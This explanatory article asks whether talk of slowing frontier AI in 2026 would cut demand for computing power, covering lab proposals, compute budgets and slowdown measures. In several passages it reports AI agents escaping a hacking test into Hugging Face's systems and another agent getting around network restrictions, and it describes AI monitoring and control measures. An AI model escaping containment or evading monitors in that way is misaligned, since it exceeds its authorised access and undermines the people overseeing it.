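# Does talk of slowing frontier AI mean that demand for computing power will fall?

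## What the AI companies said, and what chips and data centres are used for

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people in the industry call these companies AI labs. The labs depend on computing power, or compute, which is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips.

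In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said that frontier models should improve more slowly. Many investors took this to mean that the industry would need fewer chips and data centres, and chip shares fell on the next trading day, 14 September. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what the lab heads proposed and partly on who uses the chips and for what.

### Amodei's proposal

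Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he posted on his website on 12 September. He argued that labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and it means slowing progress without stopping it. He added that progress would still seem fast.

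Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) escaped a test of their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

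Amodei's plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, called embedded evaluators, each lab gives a team of outside specialists employee-level access. His example is METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Indian Express reported that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own, and he asked governments to require it of the other labs. The later steps depend on this one, because outsiders need a way to check whether a lab has kept a promise to slow down.

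The second step is for labs in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of what Amodei calls unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination is legally awkward, and he expects to need government support for it.

The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, chiefly the United States and China. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps work up to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full worldwide pause is unlikely because checking compliance would be extremely difficult. Until there is a deal between governments, he thinks any slowdown can go only so far. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull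 ahead.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Labs would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what their makers intend) and safeguard them, and the outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. In his summary, none of the three steps limits how many chips a lab may buy or how much anyone may spend on data centres. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach what he calls critical levels of capability.

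The idea of a deliberate slowdown was already three years old. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), but Kantrowitz (2026) writes in *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier* that it "went nowhere". Amodei thought it premature. He asked at the time what anyone would do with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough of misbehaviour to be worth studying.

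### How far the other leaders went

Three other leaders replied within nine hours, by Berkowitz's timings, and they agreed to rather different things.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, committed to the most. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) prints his full post on X. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", said it had been a main subject inside OpenAI for weeks, and promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-like access. Outsiders can hold him to that last promise. The post gives no rate of progress, dates or quantities.

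Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. More relevant to chip demand, Outlook India reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. A lab that did this would go on training models much as before.

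Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details "need working through". Business Standard connects his reply with a July essay in which he proposed an industry-wide standards body. The body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

The companies agreed on a direction, and Altman made one concrete promise, which concerns inspection rather than speed. Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" means and then follow through. Business Standard lists several possible meanings, including delaying a large training run, holding back a release, tightening security and doing more outside testing. OpenAI had said in August that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic did not announce specific delays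 until November, long after President Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down.

### What the labs use computing power for

People measure computing power in several ways. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, while whole sites are usually measured by their electrical power, in gigawatts. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a newer Google chip with 2.3 times the H100's capacity counts as 2.3 H100s.

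The September proposals were about using chips for capability research, which covers the training runs that produce new models and the experiments that come before them. The experiments take up the larger part. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took only a small share of each company's spending on research computing. A lab at the frontier has many plausible ideas and no one ahead of it to copy, so it has to spend heavily on trying them out. A big training run is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a research programme uses.

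The other large use is serving, or inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. It does not depend on any new model being in training. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if labs stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. How much computing power serving takes depends on what people ask for. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, told a conference covered by Kantrowitz that his firm's first AI feature used some 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task (a token is a small unit of text that a model reads or writes), while its latest agents might use one to five million.

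Safety work runs on the same chips. To find out whether a model can hack, a lab has to run it and let it try, and the Hugging Face incident began in such a test. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also requires running models. Amodei wants the extra time for this kind of work. It is hard to say how much computing power safety work takes now, because Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending does not separate it from other research computing.

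The clearest figures for the split between research and serving are Anthropic's for 2025, which Epoch AI took from press reports of the company's own projections. They are $4.1 billion for training and other research and $2.7 billion for serving. Anthropic reportedly kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving, and the serving figure is inferred from the other 60%. Research thus took about three fifths of the computing budget.

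That ratio is probably out of date. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. If serving still cost 60% of revenue, it would have cost about $9.8 billion, more than the whole compute and infrastructure bill, so serving must have become much cheaper relative to what customers pay. The totals do not show how the spending was divided.

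Inside a lab, these uses compete for the same chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, according to the Hindustan Times article *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's chip allocation in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI.

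### Who else uses the chips

The labs set off the rush to build data centres, but they do not use most of the resulting computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were installed and running. The five labs with the most computing power probably had less than half of that between them.

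| Lab | Estimated computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | More than 1 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mostly its own sites in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million or so | Its parent company |
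| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Its parent company |

The last two rows are rough guesses. Google says that about half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Gemini models for business customers. How much of Google's total goes to Google DeepMind is unclear, as is the share of Meta's chips that goes to its lab. Google and Meta use much of their computing power for other work, such as choosing the posts and advertisements that people see. Smaller AI developers and firms that run models anyone can download use some of the rest of the world's supply. Chips are also used for image and video generation, biology and robotics.

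Even so, the labs' share is growing. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry as a whole.

### How the money reaches the chipmakers

The chain of payments starts with customers. Anthropic sells subscriptions to individuals, and many businesses pay by the token. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more.

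Next the lab pays for computing power, which took about 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's running costs over those six months exceeded its revenue by $693 million, so it was also spending investors' money. Most of the payment for computing goes to hyperscalers, which are very large operators of data centres such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta (though Meta builds mostly for itself). Some goes to firms like CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out chips. Labs can also rent from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one SpaceXAI data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

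Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A lab that wanted less computing power would cut back mainly by renting less, and the owner of the chips would then decide whether to rent them to someone else or buy fewer chips next time.

The owners make the last and largest payments, to chipmakers, builders and power suppliers. These payments are capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets. Epoch AI expected the industry's AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely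 OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Some of the money Anthropic spends on computing goes back to its own investors, Amazon and Google. Together with Microsoft, they also resell Claude to their customers and keep a share of the price. That share came to about $360 million in 2025. Not all of the spending reaches Nvidia, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's chip fleet at the end of 2025, whereas OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia. A cut in research at Anthropic would therefore affect Nvidia's sales less than an equal cut at OpenAI.

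## The inference set out step by step

A lab's decision affects Nvidia only after several other companies have made their own decisions. On 14 September many commentators skipped those steps and drew conclusions about chipmakers' sales directly from what the lab heads had said. Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB, thought the warnings could signal the end of rapid growth in investment in computing power, according to *MÄRKTE USA/Schwach*, a German-language report by Dow Jones Newswires. For Deutsche Bank, the key question for markets was whether this was the first sign that the AI investment cycle might weaken. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* gave some of the intermediate reasoning, explaining that companies that slow their development plans may also spend less on computing power, and the firms that sell them chips and servers could then lose business.

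Others rejected the inference, some before markets opened on 14 September. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, still expected about $5 trillion of AI spending over the next few years. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, said in The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks* that agreement among the three chief executives "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure". Chip industry sources quoted in Liu's *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (2026) expected global demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. City Journal's *Worried About AI?* (2026) drew the opposite inference, that slowing frontier development will take more computing power.

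### Six premises

To get from "AI labs should slow down" to "chipmakers will sell less", one needs some or all of the following premises:

1. The labs act on what they have said.
2. Their action cuts the computing power that goes to capability research.
3. Other uses, such as serving and safety work, do not absorb the computing power that this frees.
4. Customers' demand for AI grows more slowly when models improve more slowly.
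5. Rival labs and other countries do not make up the difference.
6. Chip buyers respond to a lower need for computing power by ordering less.

The steps need not all be true, because a slowdown can reduce demand for chips in two ways. Labs may run fewer experiments without anyone else taking the chips, or customers may find fewer new uses for AI because the models on sale improve more slowly. Musk has suggested that labs might carry on with research and withhold new capabilities from the public, which would rule out the first but not the second. In both cases, labs must act, rivals must leave the gap unfilled and buyers must cut their orders.

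Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, accepts most of this reasoning but doubts that the labs have begun to slow down. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that they had announced no moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." But the inference doesn't require a moratorium, and Amodei has never proposed one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Part 2* also announced a first set of voluntary steps at Anthropic and outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. At least one lab has therefore begun to act, and the next question is whether steps of this kind use less computing power.

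Leung thinks a slower pace "extends the development timeline" and gives companies longer to earn a return on what they have built. Taken literally, a longer timeline gives some support to the inference he rejects. If the industry spends Ives's $5 trillion over five years instead of four, annual spending falls from $1.25 trillion to $1 trillion. Leung may mean that the boom will last longer at the same annual rate, but then total spending has to rise.

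The asset manager Invesco set out the customer route most clearly. In its view, improving models and growing adoption both drive demand for computing power and reinforce each other. A real slowdown would threaten model improvement, but Invesco expected adoption to keep growing, partly because developers can use distillation (training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a stronger one) to make today's best abilities affordable to more people. Matt Murphy of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures went further. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks current models are already good enough for the existing market, and that progress 20–30% slower would not change the economics of the business. He is not a neutral judge, because Menlo was an early investor in Anthropic and holds a stake worth about $14 billion.

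Ives denied that a gap would open. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, also doubted that the rest of the industry would accept the current ranking. Both arguments apply to a unilateral slowdown, but they are much weaker against a coordinated one, in which rivals slow together under an agreement that outsiders can check.

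Dagens PS's *Bossarna trycker på bromsen* reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" meant to hide an uncontrolled slowdown in growth. In his view, demand was already weakening, and that prompted the talk of pacing. So if chip sales do disappoint, that alone will not show that pacing was the cause.

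### Falling sales, slower growth and a less certain outlook

People who argue about whether demand will "fall" often mean different things by the word. Purchases of computing power could drop below today's level, keep growing but more slowly than buyers and sellers expected, or become harder to predict while the most likely outcome stays the same.

Suppose chipmakers sell 100 units of computing power this year and everyone expects sales to double every year. After three years they would sell 800 units. If sales grow by 50% a year instead, they reach about 338 units, which is more than three times today's sales but 58% below what everyone expected. A chipmaker that had built factories for 800 units would be in serious trouble, even though its sales had never fallen.

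Sales of computing power will grow more slowly than expected only if the labs act on their talk of slowing, rivals don't make up the difference, buyers cut orders, and at least one of the two routes to lower demand is open. The forecast already includes ordinary growth in serving models to users, so serving and rivals' purchases would have to grow faster than planned to offset the cuts.

It is much harder to conclude that demand for computing power will fall below today's level, because ordinary growth in serving and in rivals' purchases would help fill the gap. For the market as a whole, a cut in research would probably not be enough, and customers' demand would have to weaken too. In practice, this conclusion needs all six premises to hold, with large effects at each step.

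If investors can no longer rule out the premises, the outlook becomes less certain, and that alone can justify a lower share price even if every premise turns out to be false. An investor who sees a one in four chance of the slower path should expect average sales of about 684 units in the third year (a quarter of 338 plus three quarters of 800), which is 14% below the old forecast. This investor has a reason to pay less for chip shares despite thinking the inference is probably wrong. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, said that the valuations of technology companies assume a relentless pace of model development as well as strong demand.

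In much of the September argument, people were discussing different outcomes. Brooks was talking about the end of rapid growth, and Deutsche Bank only asked a question. Claudiu Cazacu, a consultant at XTB's Romanian branch, said in HotNews.ro's *Frână pe AI?* that the real effect of the statements was still unclear, though any credible sign of a slowdown could hurt AI shares. Liu's industry sources expect demand to keep rising, which contradicts none of them, because demand can rise every year and still fall far short of what chipmakers had planned for.

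### How much other uses would have to grow

Suppose capability research uses 60 of every 100 units of computing power, and everything else, including serving models, safety work and any use outside the labs, uses the other 40. If the labs cut the computing power they use for research by two-thirds, they free 40 units. Other uses then have to double, from 40 units to 80, to bring the total back to 100.

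In general, let r be the share of computing power that goes to capability research and c the fraction by which the labs cut it. The cut frees rc of the total. Other uses start from 1 − r, so to restore the total they must grow by

rc / (1 − r)

With r at 20% and the same two-thirds cut, the labs free about 13 units, and the 80 units in other uses need to grow by only 17% to absorb them. At r = 80%, other uses would have to grow by 267%. The research share matters so much because a larger share frees more chips and leaves a smaller base of other uses to absorb them.

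The right value of r depends on whose chips one counts. Anthropic's research share in 2025 was about 60%. The share for all the world's AI chips must be lower, since the biggest labs probably run less than half of those chips. That share may be rising. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses an expected shift from serving to training as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

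How long the recovery takes depends on how fast other uses grow. If they multiply by G each year, they take 12 × ln(1 + g) / ln(G) months to grow by a fraction g. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives two starting rates. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size has been growing 3.4-fold a year. The slower rates in the table are assumptions for a world in which slower progress has dampened customers' demand.

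| Research share before a two-thirds cut | Growth needed in other uses | Months if they grow 10-fold a year | Months at 3.4-fold | Months at 2-fold | Months at 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 44% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| 60% | 100% | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20.5 |
| 80% | 267% | 6.8 | 12.7 | 22.5 | 38.5 |

The tenfold column is almost certainly too optimistic. Tokens are a poor measure of chip time, because some models use far more of it per token than others and developers keep making models more efficient. Epoch AI says it does not know the average size of the models behind current demand. Serving also cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long, so 3.4-fold annual growth is a better guide to what has been happening. At that rate, if a lab that used 60% of its computing power for research stopped research completely, growth in serving would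 make up for the lost demand in about nine months.

These months measure the time it takes to get back to today's level, but the forecast keeps rising in the meantime. If the labs make a single cut and every use then grows at the planned rate, the total stays below the forecast by rc permanently, which is 40% in the 60% case and 13% in the 20% case.

There is a further complication, which makes the formula look kinder to chipmakers than it is. It deals with computing power in use, whereas chipmakers sell additions to it (and replacements for old chips, which are left out here). When other uses have grown just enough to restore the total, nobody needs any extra chips. Suppose the total doubled last year from 50 units to 100, so that chipmakers sold 50. To sell another 50 this year, they need the total to reach 150. If chipmakers' sales last year were a share a of the total now in use, other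 uses have to grow over the year by

(rc + a) / (1 − r)

With a at 50%, that means growth of 225% when research had 60% of the chips, and 79% when it had 20%.

A 20% share for research is more plausible for the whole market. If other uses double over the year, they grow from 80 units to 160, research falls from 20 to about 7, and the total rises from 100 to about 167. Chipmakers sell about 67 units, which is a third more than the year before but a third less than the 100 they would have sold if everything had doubled. With research at 60%, the total would stay at 100 and they would sell nothing.

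Luria's prediction depends on the same difference between use and purchases. If progress slows, he told Roytburg, the hyperscalers will "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue and profits could keep rising while their capital expenditure fell. He compared them to Amazon, which cut back warehouse building after the pandemic and saw its cash flow surge as it kept using the warehouses it had. On this view, chip sales can fall steeply in a year when people use more AI than ever.

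### Demand and sales during a shortage

All of this assumes that buyers can get the chips they want. When they cannot, there is unmet demand, meaning that buyers would purchase more computing power at current prices if anyone could supply it. Sales are then limited by what chipmakers can make.

Suppose chipmakers can supply 100 units and buyers want 150. Chipmakers sell 100, and buyers wait for the other 50. If demand drops by a fifth, to 120, chipmakers still sell 100 units and the queue shrinks from 50 to 20. Sales fall only if demand drops by more than a third, so sales figures alone would not reveal a smaller drop.

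Early signs of falling demand would include shorter waiting times and fewer customers willing to pay extra for early delivery. Rental prices would probably fall even sooner, because firms that rent out chips by the hour can change their prices overnight, while chipmakers are still filling orders placed long before. Invesco uses rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip as a proxy for demand, and in September it considered them healthy. Bank of America's analysts watched memory chip prices for the same reason and found them unchanged, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*.

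A drop in rental prices would bring in users whom the shortage had priced out. Epoch AI expected a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, and some of them would presumably move back. But lower prices would also reduce what data centre owners earn from each chip, giving them less reason to order more. A lab's decision to rent fewer chips could therefore lead to a smaller order to Nvidia, perhaps much later.

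The protection the queue gives depends on how much of it is real. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, says demand is running ahead of supply. Altman agreed in November that supply was still short. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports his warning that several chipmakers are assuming in their plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will buy huge volumes from each of them. If the chipmakers are counting the same purchases more than once, some will miss their forecasts even if no lab slows down.

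## Which kinds of slowing would use less computing power

A lab can slow down without turning off any chips. It can let inspectors in, withhold a finished model or start a training run a few weeks late while its researchers keep running experiments much as before. Other proposals would take most of the chips away from research. How much any of these proposals could affect chipmakers depends first on how much computing power research uses.

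### How Anthropic divides its computing power

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than the projections for 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, used the company's reported costs to estimate how it divided its spending on computing power.

| Anthropic's spending on computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
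| Total, including infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while research and internal use rose from about half to at least 66%. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, so research's share does not necessarily shrink when sales grow quickly.

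The 66% overstates the share spent on capability research because it also includes safety research and the staff's own use of Claude. The figures also measure spending, and a dollar may buy more chip time for one job than for another. They don't show how much computing power customers wanted, either. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available, so the 27% partly reflects how the company divided a limited supply.

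There is no equivalent for OpenAI, which filed its own prospectus confidentially. One lab's accounts are weak evidence about the whole industry, but they suggest that a lab that cut research deeply would free most of its chips.

### Outside evaluators and closer monitoring

Embedded evaluators, whatever their access, have no say over how many chips a lab uses, so they could reduce chip use only indirectly, by finding something that makes the lab stop a run. Amodei says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

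The extra checking also uses computing power. For models above a certain level of ability, OpenAI now runs automated monitors on all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If monitored work took up a third of a lab's chips, the lab would need nearly 7% more computing power to do the same work.

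Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This may slow capability research, but most labs have more ideas than chips to test them on, so the remaining researchers could probably keep the same hardware busy.

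### Keeping finished models from the public

Anthropic is holding some models back, much as Musk suggested labs might. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

Several experts who spoke to CNA for *'Trading chaos for reliability'* expected the September proposals to end up looking like this. Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, thought a slowdown would most likely mean a longer gap between building a model and releasing it, with more testing and less aggressive growth in training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing, since they don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs.

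Slower releases leave training unchanged, and heavier testing may take a few extra chips. Serving could use more or less computing power, because slower releases hold back new uses of AI but new models are often cheaper to run. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a mix of lower prices and better efficiency. Customers who have to stay on an older model may use more chip time per task than they would on its successor.

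### Delaying a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay is at least six weeks and will be longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

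Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as Mynavi News notes, and this limits how many chips the delay can free. Anthropic has not published what share of its chips the run would have used. If it were a tenth, which is a guess, leaving those chips idle for the full six weeks would lose the company a little over 1% of its chip time for the year. Other experiments can use the chips, so they probably don't sit idle. The run still takes place, so most of any computing power saved in 2026 is used in 2027 instead.

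The delay does little to slow progress either, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and campaigns for a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's modelled estimate that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect. The most likely reason the effect is so small is that most progress comes from the experiments, which Anthropic has not stopped.

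### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI has cut back its research more than Anthropic has, though only for short periods. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and did smaller-scale training instead. It also suspended experiments in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and a significant number of these were still on hold in August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

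A second pause followed on 20 September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training exercise. In a response printed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said it stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair.

These pauses must have taken some chips off frontier research while they lasted. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many, or what it did with them instead. It was certainly short of chips, and some demand was going unmet. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had closed its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers to save capacity.

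It is harder to tell how OpenAI's promises for the future would affect demand for chips. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far the intelligence of AI may exceed that of people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The essay sets no limit on computing power, and it calls for continuing to build smarter AI.

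OpenAI would measure these thresholds partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next token, with lower scores being better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can better monitor what models are doing, but he does not say where it should be.

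A limit of this kind would restrict the finished model, not the number of chips used to make it. Once a lab reached the limit, it would have little reason to run a bigger pretraining job, which could cut demand for chips. But it would still have many other uses for them. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure progress made outside pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that made recent models so much more capable, so a lab at the limit could use its spare chips for reinforcement learning.

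### Waiting periods

In its other experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains. Security and safety researchers may use the model during that time if Anthropic has judged it safe to run internally. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

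This kind of slowing has hardly anything to do with the number of chips. During the wait, Anthropic's research agents run on the previous model, and researchers can launch as many experiments as before. The agents may do worse work, so each chip-hour of research will probably produce less progress. Slowing research by making it less efficient gives a lab no reason to rent less hardware, and might even give it a reason to rent more.

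Lifland uses two milestones to estimate what waiting periods would achieve. The first is when AI matches the best human researchers and AI research becomes fully automated. The second is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
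| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All of these are medians from wide distributions. The 14-day row assumes that the lab keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid automation, but Anthropic has so far promised only a trial. The 60–90-day row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland himself calls generous. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might seldom trigger it, and the delay would then be shorter.

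### Research compute caps

None of the steps so far limits how much computing power goes to research. A cap on research compute would, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is the more promising approach. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach dangerous thresholds without matching safeguards. Anthropic has not adopted a cap.

The most detailed design is the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Labs would first disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. The labs would then move computing power from capability research to customers and safety work.

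Disclosure starts with a log of every job on a lab's chips, giving the type of chip, how long the job ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job launched. For serving, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab will train on the results.

The lab then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs using AI and human judgement. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The lab must also estimate how much of its hardware was idle because it had broken down or because new racks were not yet in use.

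Labs might publish reports every two weeks. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each report include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the lab had classed as something other than capability research. The lab would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, eventually in their financial disclosures.

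They do not think this basic version could withstand cheating. A lab might do capability research on outside computers that the log misses, or label it as something else. They argue that additional safeguards could reduce the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried hard to mislead the auditor.

They illustrate the effect with an invented lab:

| Use of computing power (illustration) | Before | After |
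|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research loses 70% of its chips, and serving grows to about 2.7 times its former size. The total stays the same because the picture assumes that the lab keeps all its chips and finds customers for them, which the plan does not guarantee. By the break-even formula, everything outside capability research would have to grow by a combined 125% to fill the gap. The formula does not show how quickly customers could supply that growth.

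The starting figure of 64% and Anthropic's 66% do not confirm each other, even though they are close. The 64% is an example that excludes safety research, while Anthropic's figure includes it and is estimated from real accounts. If labs published these disclosures, investors would have measured shares for more than one company.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems can do AI research themselves. This cap is slightly tighter than the one in the illustration, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They think a year is probably too short, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

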